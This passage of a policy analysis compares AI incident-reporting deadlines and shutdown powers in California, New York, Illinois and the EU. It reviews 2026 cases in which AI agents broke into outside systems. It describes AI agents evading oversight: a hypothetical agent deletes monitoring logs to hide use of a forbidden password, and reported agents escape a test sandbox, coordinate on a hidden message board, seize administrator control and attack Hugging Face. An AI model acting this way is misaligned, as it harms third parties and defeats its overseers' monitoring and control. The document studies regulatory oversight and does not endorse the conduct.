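SB 53 doesn't define discovery. The word could refer to the day someone at the company first sees the event, or the day the company realizes that the event meets the legal definition. The two can be weeks apart for an incident involving injury. Engineers might know on the first day that an outsider had stolen a model's weights, and learn only much later that the thief had used the model to hurt someone. The theft becomes a critical safety incident only once someone is injured, so the 15 days could hardly begin earlier. The choice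 between the two readings matters more for deception, which needs no injury, because a company that counts from its own legal conclusion can delay the deadline by taking longer to reach that conclusion.

The 15-day window is in tension with the law's stated aims. In its findings, the California Legislature calls timely reporting essential so that public authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and can respond effectively. Reporting is therefore meant to do more than provide evidence for later policy, but a developer can comply with the law by telling OES about an ongoing risk on the 15th day.

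No clause limits how long a company may take to discover an incident. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but each company chooses its own method. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* points out that SB 53 does not require real-time monitoring.

### New York's 72 hours

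In New York, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has.

The reasonable-belief test makes delay harder because the 72 hours start once the company's staff have the relevant facts, even if its lawyers are still debating the definition. An authority could later check logs, emails and internal chat messages to see when staff had those facts. The text doesn't specify whose knowledge counts, though, so a company might argue that it learned the facts only when an engineer passed them on to someone responsible for safety.

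The law joins the two starting points with "or" and doesn't say which prevails when they fall on different days. The earlier one makes more sense. A company will nearly always have grounds for a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination, so if the later date prevailed, the reasonable-belief test would have almost no effect and a company could extend its deadline by putting off the decision. If $t_d$ is the time of the determination and $t_b$ the time when the company has the facts for a reasonable belief, the latest filing time would then be

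$$t_{\text{report}} = \min(t_d,\; t_b) + 72 \text{ hours}$$

According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), DIGIT's official page gives both starting points, as the statute does, without ranking them.

Illinois avoided the problem with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, officially the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers the same four kinds of incident and also gives developers 72 hours to report, but the time is counted only from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Reports go to the state's attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single agency.

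### One incident under both laws

A hypothetical case shows how far apart the deadlines are. A developer uses one of its own frontier models as a coding agent inside the company. On Monday, March 1, 2027, the agent starts deleting entries from the logs that the company's monitoring software reads, to hide its use of a password it was not supposed to have.

An engineer finds the gaps in the logs on Thursday, March 4, at 10:00. By 10:00 on Friday, her team has established that the agent deleted the entries, that no test was under way, and that the password would have let the agent launch cyberattacks from the company's servers undetected. These facts support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. On Tuesday, March 9, at 15:00, managers and lawyers formally agree that one has.

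| Law and reading | Clock starts | Latest filing |
|---|---|---|
| New York, earlier starting point | Friday, March 5, 10:00 | Monday, March 8, 10:00 |
| New York, if the determination prevailed | Tuesday, March 9, 15:00 | Friday, March 12, 15:00 |
| Illinois | Friday, March 5, 10:00 | Monday, March 8, 10:00 |
| California, if discovery means finding the deleted entries | Thursday, March 4 | Friday, March 19 |
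| California, if discovery means the formal conclusion | Tuesday, March 9 | Wednesday, March 24 |

On the more likely readings, New York would receive a report seven days after the agent began deleting entries, and California would receive one after 18 days. Both delays include the three days before the engineer noticed, which make up nearly half of New York's delay.

A company bound by both laws will probably send one report to every state at once, because it gains little by holding back a document that New York already has. From January 2027, the 72-hour limit may therefore become the deadline in California too, in practice. A developer could still comply with both laws by filing in New York on March 8 and in California on March 19. DIGIT may share reports with other government bodies, but it doesn't have to.

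### The imminent-danger deadline

All three laws contain the same emergency clause, which gives a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority after discovering that a critical safety incident threatens someone with imminent death or serious physical injury. This looks like the provision most likely to lead to a halt, but its wording limits it in several ways.

The clause applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. Unless the model has deceived its developer, that means someone has been injured or killed, or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. Suppose a frontier model working as an agent gets into a water company's control system and starts raising the dose of a treatment chemical. The developer's staff see this in their logs a few hours before the water reaches people's homes. Nobody has been hurt, the weights are secure, and the agent hasn't tried to hide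 what it is doing. This is plainly an emergency, but it isn't yet a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour limit doesn't apply. The limit could begin to apply when the first person falls ill, if the developer has lost control of the model in the legal sense.

Most companies in that position would call the water company or the police at once, whatever the law required. The gap matters mainly for a company that is reluctant to call, or whose lawyers are deciding what it must disclose while its engineers are still working out what the model is doing.

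The shorter deadline also applies only when the danger is physical. If a model's cyberattack had already done $2 billion in damage and was still spreading through banks, it would be a critical safety incident. But without an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have the ordinary 72 hours to report it in New York, or 15 days in California.

The developer may send the notice to any authority appropriate to the nature of the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction over it. OES could qualify as a public safety agency, but the developer doesn't have to choose it, and the New York law doesn't direct the notice to DIGIT. The Assembly committee simply describes the California notice as going to law enforcement.

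This flexibility makes sense as a way to rescue people. If a model has helped someone produce a dangerous pathogen, the police and the health department can find the person and protect the public, while an office that supervises AI companies can't. It works less well for stopping a model, because the official who takes the call may know nothing about AI and may not realize that the same model is running in thousands of other places. The laws also don't require that official to tell OES, DIGIT or the Illinois agency.

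The state's AI office may therefore learn of the emergency only from the ordinary report. Under DIGIT's guidance, as Infobae describes it, New York's 24-hour notice doesn't replace the 72-hour report. Wiley reads the law the same way in its alert. If both deadlines run from the same moment, DIGIT could find out two days after the police do. In California the difference could be 14 days.

California's wording leaves some doubt about whether OES must get a separate report. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour clause, so a developer could argue that an urgent notice to the police replaces the later report. But New York's law uses the same phrase, and its office still expects both. OES should be able to take the same view, since the 15-day rule covers "any" critical safety incident. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's web page on reporting, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial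 Intelligence Act*, directs developers to a secure portal for critical safety incidents and summaries of risk assessments. It doesn't mention the 24-hour notice or whom to contact in an emergency.

Even when everything works, a 24-hour deadline is too slow for some incidents. In the water example, the harm would be complete long before the deadline. The deadline suits dangers that build over days, such as a criminal group assembling a weapon with a model's help.

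### What a report has to contain

California and New York require their reporting channels to collect four pieces of information:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

Illinois includes the same four items on its form but requires developers to disclose only the date, the reasons and the statement. None of the three states specifies what the 24-hour notice must contain, so a brief phone call could satisfy the requirement.

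These four items are probably enough for an annual count of incidents, but not for deciding whether to stop a model. In the March 2027 example, the developer could file a complete report saying only that the incident began on March 1, that it qualifies because a model used deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring and thereby increased catastrophic risk, that an internal coding agent deleted log entries to conceal its use of a password, and that the incident involved internal use. An official reading it could not tell which model was responsible, whether it was still running, whether the company had withdrawn the password, or whether customers were using the same model. The report wouldn't have to name an engineer who could answer these questions.

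The EU's Code of Practice calls for much more in an initial report, including the model involved, the chain of events and the company's response. Developers are free to add these details to a report in California or New York, and many probably will, but an official who has to decide quickly can't rely on having them.

The reasons are the most useful of the four items. For a deception incident, the company must explain why it believes that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A developer has little to gain from exaggerating that increase, so an official could give the explanation considerable weight. Its value depends on how much detail the company gives, and the laws set no minimum level of detail.

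The rules on follow-up reports are also looser than in the EU. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, whereas the EU Code requires regular updates until the incident is resolved. The first report, which has the least detail, may therefore be the only one a state receives, although officials can call the company and ask for more information.

New York can improve on this without a new law. According to the Wiley alert, DIGIT can write rules that add reporting requirements, including information from after an incident. It could require the model's name, its current status and a contact available at all hours. In California, OES may be able to add questions to its form, since SB 53 lists what the form must include but doesn't rule out other questions. It is less clear that a developer would have to answer them.

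In both California and New York, the state office may designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then comply by following that rule instead. New York would still require a copy of each report when the developer sends it to the federal authorities. California's law, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, has no such requirement, so OES might not receive reports directly. Neither state appears to have designated a federal rule so far.

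### Changes since October 2026

The reporting clauses don't seem to have changed. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026), a copy of New York's definitions checked in November, still had the April 3 text.

To prepare for the law to take effect, New York opened an online portal on November 10, where developers with more than $500 million in revenue must register by January 1, 2027. The state attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws on November 17, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Lawmakers have also proposed a "RAISE Act 2.0" with much higher fines, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

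California's Department of Technology is collecting public comments on the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. SB 53 requires the department to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The review could change which companies have to report, but it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The first annual summary of incidents from OES is due the same day, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the summary includes examples, they may be the first official indication of how the state interprets the deception item.

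The table sets out the state rules.

| Law | Trigger | Start of the clock | Limit | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days | OES |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incident | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | DIGIT |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incident | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
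| All three | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovery of that risk | 24 hours | Any appropriate authority, such as the police |

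## Who reads the reports, and who could order a halt?

An official who reads an incident report can stop the model only if the law gives that official's agency the power. National authorities in the European Union have this power over AI products, and the European Commission can press the developer of a general-purpose model to withdraw it. The offices that receive reports in California and New York can study and forward them, but they can't order a developer to shut down a model.

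### National authorities in the EU

Article 73(8) of the EU AI Act gives a market surveillance authority seven days from receiving a report to take "appropriate measures". If $D$ is the outer limit for reporting, the longest lawful wait between the provider becoming aware of an incident and the first official measure is

$$T_{\max} = D + 7 \text{ days}$$

The dates below assume that the provider becomes aware on 1 March 2028.

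| Incident | Outer limit $D$ | Longest wait $T_{\max}$ | Report due | Measure due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or widespread infringement | 2 days | 9 days | 3 March | 10 March |
| Death | 10 days | 17 days | 11 March | 18 March |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 22 days | 16 March | 23 March |

The wait should often be shorter, because a provider that establishes the cause early must report at once and the authority may act on the day the report arrives. But these figures exclude the time before the provider noticed anything. Nine days is far too long for a failing power grid, so a useful response would depend on officials moving much faster than the Act requires.

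The seven days run from the date of the notification, and a provider may first file an incomplete notification. An authority may therefore have to decide what measure to take before the provider has finished investigating.

The available measures come from Article 19 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products already on the market. If a product presents a serious risk and nothing else would remove that risk, the authority must ensure its withdrawal or recall, or prohibit its supply. A risk is serious when the likelihood and severity of harm together call for rapid intervention, and the authority must carry out a risk assessment before deciding that a risk is serious. Withdrawal stops further supply. Recall, as the AI Act defines it for AI systems, includes disabling a system that organizations are already using, so it is the closest equivalent to a halt. The authority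 can also order milder measures, such as requiring the provider to fix the fault or warn users.

Article 19 covers only serious risks, and not every serious incident involves one. A hiring tool that discriminates against older applicants may breach their fundamental rights without requiring rapid intervention. It isn't clear what the authority would have to do within seven days in such a case.

The company's right to a hearing is another difficulty. Under Article 18 of the 2019 regulation, an authority must normally give a company at least 10 working days to comment before deciding against it. That is two weeks, and Article 73(8) allows only seven days. The authority can skip the hearing if health, safety or another public interest makes the decision urgent, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its action. A halt within seven days will therefore nearly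 always depend on the authority treating the case as urgent.

Authorities also have a slower procedure under Article 79 of the AI Act. They evaluate a system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and can then order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company fails to do so, the authority can provisionally ban the system. The procedure also covers systems outside the high-risk category. The EU didn't postpone Article 79, so authorities can probably use it now, even though the duty to report under Article 73 doesn't yet bind anyone in practice.

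A national ban covers only that country's market. Other member states must follow it if neither they nor the Commission objects within three months, though a company might stop the system everywhere sooner. Article 73(11) requires the authority to notify the Commission of an incident immediately, even if it has taken no action. If an incident involves a breach of fundamental rights, the authority must also tell the national bodies that protect those rights.

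Data protection authorities can ban a company from processing personal data under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation. On March 30, 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing a data breach ten days earlier among other reasons. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on April 28 after making changes. Few AI services can run without processing personal data, so such an order can amount to a halt, but authorities can issue one only where the danger involves a violation of data protection law.

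### The Commission and general-purpose models

Reports about general-purpose models with systemic risk go to the AI Office, which has no deadline like the seven days in Article 73. The next steps depend mainly on Articles 92 and 93 of the Act.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states. It can do so to check compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and bring in independent experts. Before requesting access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. None of these steps has a fixed length, and together they would probably take weeks.

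Article 93 lets the Commission request any of the following where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the Act's general duties for these models
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it
- restriction of the model's supply, withdrawal or recall

Before making a request, the Commission may hold another structured dialogue. If the developer then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

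Only the item on reducing systemic risk mentions an evaluation. Read literally, the article would allow the Commission to request a recall on the day a report arrives, without any evaluation. A developer could object that it makes little sense to require an evaluation before a milder measure but not before the harshest one, and that a recall is hardly "necessary and appropriate" until someone outside the company has examined the model. The text better supports the literal reading, but the Commission would take a legal risk if it relied on a first report alone.

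The Act's term for this is a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer for failing to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply, so a developer willing to risk the fine could keep its model running in the meantime.

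These powers are poorly suited to unreleased models. Withdrawal and recall concern models on the market, and under Article 2(8), the Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could ask a developer to pause an internal test or a training run, but the developer would have a good argument that it didn't have to comply.

The AI Office is in a stronger position with products that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. It supervises many of these products in place of the national authorities and should be able to use the powers of a market surveillance authority over them. But an order to disable the chatbot would leave the underlying model available to other businesses.

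### California

OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. SB 53 sets no deadline for these reviews and gives OES no power to act against a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that California cannot currently order an immediate shutdown.

SB 53's penalties mostly concern paperwork. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the state attorney general must seek in court. The law sets no fine for smaller frontier developers that fail to report. It also penalizes a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. If the developer promised there to suspend a model under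 certain conditions, an incident report could help the attorney general show that it broke that promise, but only after the fact.

It is uncertain how soon anyone at OES reads a report. Developers file through a portal on the web page of the agency's cybersecurity center, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The page lists no hours. The center also takes reports of cyberattacks online, by phone and by email, again without stating hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025), a report to the legislature, describes intelligence analysts "often working beyond standard hours" to keep up with requests, which suggests that the center works mainly by day.

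OES has people on duty at night. An OES witness told a legislative hearing that experts staff the State Warning Center 24 hours a day, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. The center detects incidents and notifies local, state and federal government, according to Cal OES's *California State Warning Center Mobile Command Unit Is Now Operational*. Cal OES's *State Operations Center (SOC)* describes a separate team with a rotating duty officer who handles incident reports at any hour. None of these sources mentions AI incident reports, so it isn't clear whether a filing in the portal alerts anyone on the night shift. If it doesn't, a report filed at 23:00 on a Friday might go unread until 8:00 on Monday, 57 hours later.

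The cybersecurity center could still act on a report. It has an incident response team, it can warn likely victims, and the California Highway Patrol is one of its partners. If a model were breaking into hospital networks, the center could help the hospitals defend themselves while the developer decided what to do. It is less suited to an incident involving a biological weapon, and it was short of staff before SB 53 took effect. It estimated that existing demands for analysis of generative AI threats alone would require a 200% increase in output.

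SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down promptly and completely before training could begin, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. The requirement covered training runs and the copies that the developer controlled. SB 53 has no such requirement. The Assembly committee's analysis, *SB 53*, describes an amendment under which developers would only have disclosed whether they could shut a model down. SB 1047 would not have let state officials order a shutdown themselves, though the attorney general could have asked a court for an order.

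A court could order a halt. California's attorney general can already ask a judge to stop an unlawful business practice, and judges can issue temporary orders within days. The attorney general would need a legal claim and evidence, and an incident report might supply some of the evidence. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The governor could also try to use the state's police power during a proclaimed emergency, but no governor appears to have used it against an AI model.

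Newsom now wants the state itself to be able to order a halt. In September he ordered officials to study a kill switch, which CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* describes as a way to disable a model if serious safety problems emerge. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the resulting recommendations, which include authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. UA.News reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans will lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

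Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the power would apply when a developer cannot or will not contain the danger itself. This makes it a backup for the developer's own decision. The recommendations would also cut the ordinary reporting window to 48 hours. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. The legislature does not return until December 7, so the proposal has no legal force yet.

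### New York

New York's DIGIT will also have to review developers' reports, and it may review those from the public. The reporting section of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, gives DIGIT no power to stop a model. The rest of the law doesn't seem to either, since Governor Hochul said in September only that the state could investigate safeguards such as a kill switch (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

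DIGIT can write rules, but a rule letting it halt models would probably need a clearer basis in the statute. The Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, has strong powers over the banks and insurers it licenses. The department might tell them to stop using a dangerous model, but it doesn't license AI developers.

The new office is small. It hired its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026, a little over three months before the first reports could arrive. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. The office will have some technical help from a new center at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. Neither the state's announcements nor the statute indicates that anyone will read incident reports at night.

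Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, fines give a company a reason to file a report, but an official can't use them to make the company stop a model it has reported on time.

### Passing reports across borders

A model that misbehaves in one place is usually running in many others, but no law requires officials in California or New York to alert their counterparts elsewhere. California's OES may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the text in Counsel Stack. Other states and foreign governments aren't on that list. New York's office, by contrast, may send reports to "other governmental entities", which would include California and might include a foreign regulator. The statute suggests that the office weigh the severity of the incident and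 any continuing risk when deciding whether to share a report.

Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. New York's exemption also covers reports that DIGIT has passed on to other government bodies, which should make officials more willing to share them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending such reports between states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. DIGIT would still have to decide to use it.

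European officials have more duties to share information with one another. Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets but allows authorities to issue warnings and exchange information. The Commission and member states can give confidential information to a regulator outside the EU only if they have an agreement with that regulator to protect it. No such agreement with California or New York appears to be public.

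In practice, the company is the main link between jurisdictions, because it has to file separately in each. This works when an incident meets every jurisdiction's definition. If a model deceives its developer without harming anyone, New York may receive a report within 72 hours while the developer concludes that it does not have to report the incident to the AI Office. European officials would then learn of it only if the developer reported it voluntarily or DIGIT chose to tell them.

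The United States and China have begun to build an AI incident channel, which the US government announced in September 2026 after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither government appears to have published what would trigger a message, who would answer it or how much technical detail it could contain. Nothing public suggests that either country could make the other stop a model. An incident report filed in California could reach the channel only if OES forwarded it to the federal government and a federal official decided to tell China.

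### The US federal government

No federal law appears to require AI developers to report safety incidents, and none appears to let an agency halt a model simply because it is dangerous. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which took that name in 2025, was designed to test models through voluntary agreements with developers.

In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive to Anthropic, issued under the department's power over exports, took a public AI service offline. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which probably explains why the directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. An incident report could prompt another such order. But export controls are aimed at foreign access, so a company that could separate its American users from everyone else might keep serving them. The controls would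 also be a poor way to stop an internal model used only by American staff.

A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut down an AI system, according to Spangler. That resembles the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. The Trump administration has created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with its policy of minimal regulation. If California enacts its shutdown power, the first shutdown order could lead to a dispute with the federal government as well as with the developer.

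### Who could stop what

The answer changes once a model is still inside the company, where stopping it would cost the least.

| Who | Service on the market | Unreleased model or training run |
|---|---|---|
| EU national authority | Can order a recall or ban within its own country | Probably no power |
| European Commission | Can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a developer that refuses | Doubtful |
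| OES and DIGIT | No power | No power |
| State attorney general | Can ask a court for an order | Can ask a court for an order |
| US Commerce Department | Can block foreign access, which may force a full stop | Can block access by foreign staff |
| Developer | Can stop it, except for copies it doesn't control | Can stop it at any time |

Of the bodies that receive incident reports, only the European ones could lawfully act against a model based on a report, and mainly after the model's release. In California and New York, an official who receives an alarming report can call the developer and ask it to stop. Many developers would agree, especially if they expected a lawsuit or bad publicity, but without a court order the decision remains theirs.

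## Did the AI break-ins of 2026 produce reports, and how quickly?

During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organizations' computer systems. In the best-documented cases, this happened during the companies' own tests, and nobody had told the agents to attack an outsider. California's SB 53 was already in force, but there is no public sign that any company reported these break-ins under it. A state official said the most serious one, the attack on Hugging Face, didn't require a report. The public learned of the break-ins from the developers, a victim or the press, sometimes months later.

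### The incidents

| Event | Who noticed | Link to the developer | Government told | Public told | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three organizations' systems, from April | Anthropic, by July 30 | By July 30 | Unclear | July 30 | External hacking tests, from July 23 |
| OpenAI agents use other people's Hugging Face accounts, May 26 | OpenAI staff see forbidden internet access, late May | Late May, at least in part | Unclear | August | None |
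| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May | Unclear | September 4, in the press | Unclear | September 4 | None known |
| Google agents reach an outside system, May | Unclear | Google confirms it in September | Unclear | September | None known |
| OpenAI agents reach Australia's Medicare portal, June 18 | OpenAI, August | August | September 10 | Unclear | None known |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face, that week; OpenAI, July 19 | July 20 | By July 16 (Hugging Face); soon after July 20 (OpenAI) | July 16 (Hugging Face); July 21 (OpenAI) | Tests from July 19, the main model by July 25 |
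| An unreleased OpenAI model posts to GitHub, by July 20 | OpenAI | By July 20 | Unclear | July 20 | OpenAI pauses the model |
| Meta models enter outside systems, date unclear | Unclear | By August 24 | Unclear | By August 24 | Unclear |

The dates for the Hugging Face attack are the firmest, because the attacker's developer and the victim both published accounts. The German case became public through a Reuters report, according to Pho's (2026) article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the GitHub case, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* mentions Meta's. The dates for Google and the Medicare portal are less certain.

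At least three months passed between the first break-in by Anthropic's Claude models and the disclosure on July 30. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* confirms that the models got into three outside organizations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the break-ins to badly configured tests going back to April. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

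In the case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the delay built up at two stages. OpenAI learned that its agents had reached the portal at least 44 days after the event, and the Australian government heard 84 days after the event. No Australian equivalent of the American or European rules set a deadline. A 72-hour limit would have expired by September 3 at the latest, a week before the government heard. A 15-day limit would have been missed only if OpenAI had known before August 26.

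### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a more restricted form, also took part. Around 1,200 agents found an improvised message board where they could cooperate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

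OpenAI had several warnings. OpenAI lists them in its technical report:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to.
- **June 27:** a security monitor raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
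- **July 5:** the same service had failed the night before under heavy use by agents. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the hacking tests on July 7.

By July 8 the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

On June 27, responders correctly traced a genuine alert to its source but judged that the behavior didn't justify a halt. On July 5, the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or what it implied, although colleagues had seen it in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response.

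Much of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. The company brought in METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to study how the agents behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says they examined the period from July 7 to 13, while Mission Local says June 26 to July 13. Neither period includes May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company investigated and fixed the problem.

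### How the attack came to light

The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. Over the weekend they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The last large data transfer in OpenAI's timeline began at 00:54 on Monday, July 13.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, announced that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and had reported it to law enforcement. That report was probably the first notice any government received. It couldn't have helped anyone stop the right model, because Hugging Face didn't know which model had powered the attack or who was running it. The company thought it might have been an openly published model or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed.

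On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had exposed its own data. OpenAI received an internal security alert at 12:03 on July 19 and began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, still unaware of the connection to Hugging Face. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems and took control of an underlying machine. Halting the runs when the alert arrived could therefore have prevented some of the harm.

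OpenAI made the connection the next day. Its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. Hugging Face also said that the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers had turned up in its own investigation.

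So by July 20 each company held half of the evidence. If Hugging Face's report had reached an office able to ask every large developer whether the attack had come from its systems, someone might have traced it to OpenAI as early as July 16. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could have stopped the agents before they broke into OpenAI's own network on July 19. Tracing the attack would have depended on OpenAI checking its tests thoroughly when asked.

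OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on July 21, one day after discovering it. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not say when. Federal lawmakers seem to have relied on public information. On July 31, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter whose footnotes cite OpenAI's blog and news articles (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

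### When reports would have been due

Suppose every reporting rule had applied to the attack, with each deadline counted from July 20, when OpenAI knew its agents were probably responsible.

| Rule | Limit | Latest filing | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, imminent danger to people | 24 hours | July 21 | 8 |
| New York and Illinois, ordinary limit | 72 hours | July 23 | 10 |
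| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | July 25 | 12 |
| California, ordinary limit | 15 days | August 4 | 22 |

None of these reports could have protected Hugging Face. About 44 hours passed between the first theft of secrets and the last large transfer of data, and only a halt before that transfer could have prevented any of the main loss. OpenAI's alert came about 199 hours after the attack began. Even if the law had required a report within a minute of the alert, the report would have arrived six days too late.

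The result is different when time is counted from the dates OpenAI staff learned of the agents' earlier behavior, as in the next table. No current rule clearly required a report on any of that behavior, so the table shows only what a broader reporting duty could have achieved.

| What OpenAI staff had learned | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet (May 26) | May 29 | June 10 |
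| A hacking test was behind unusual network activity (June 27) | June 30 | July 12 |
| Agents had administrator control of a shared service (July 5) | July 8 | July 20 |

With a 72-hour limit, all three reports would have arrived before the attack. With a 15-day limit, only the May report would have. A shorter reporting window would therefore help a good deal if the duty covers near misses, but hardly at all if it covers only completed attacks like this one.

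A report on June 30 might still not have led to a halt. An official would have learned that agents in a hacking test were using a software service to pass notes, but OpenAI's own responders knew more than that and let the test continue. The duty to report might have helped more inside the company. Someone would have had to write down what happened and show it to managers, so the leaders who handled the July 5 outage might have known about the message board.

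A report filed after July 20 could still have helped get the model fully shut down. OpenAI reported shutting down all work with the research model's family by July 23, but it did not stop all training and use of the model and its derivatives until July 25. It found one more version still running and shut it down on July 29. A 72-hour report would have reached an official two days before the July 25 stop, leaving a little time to insist on a complete shutdown.

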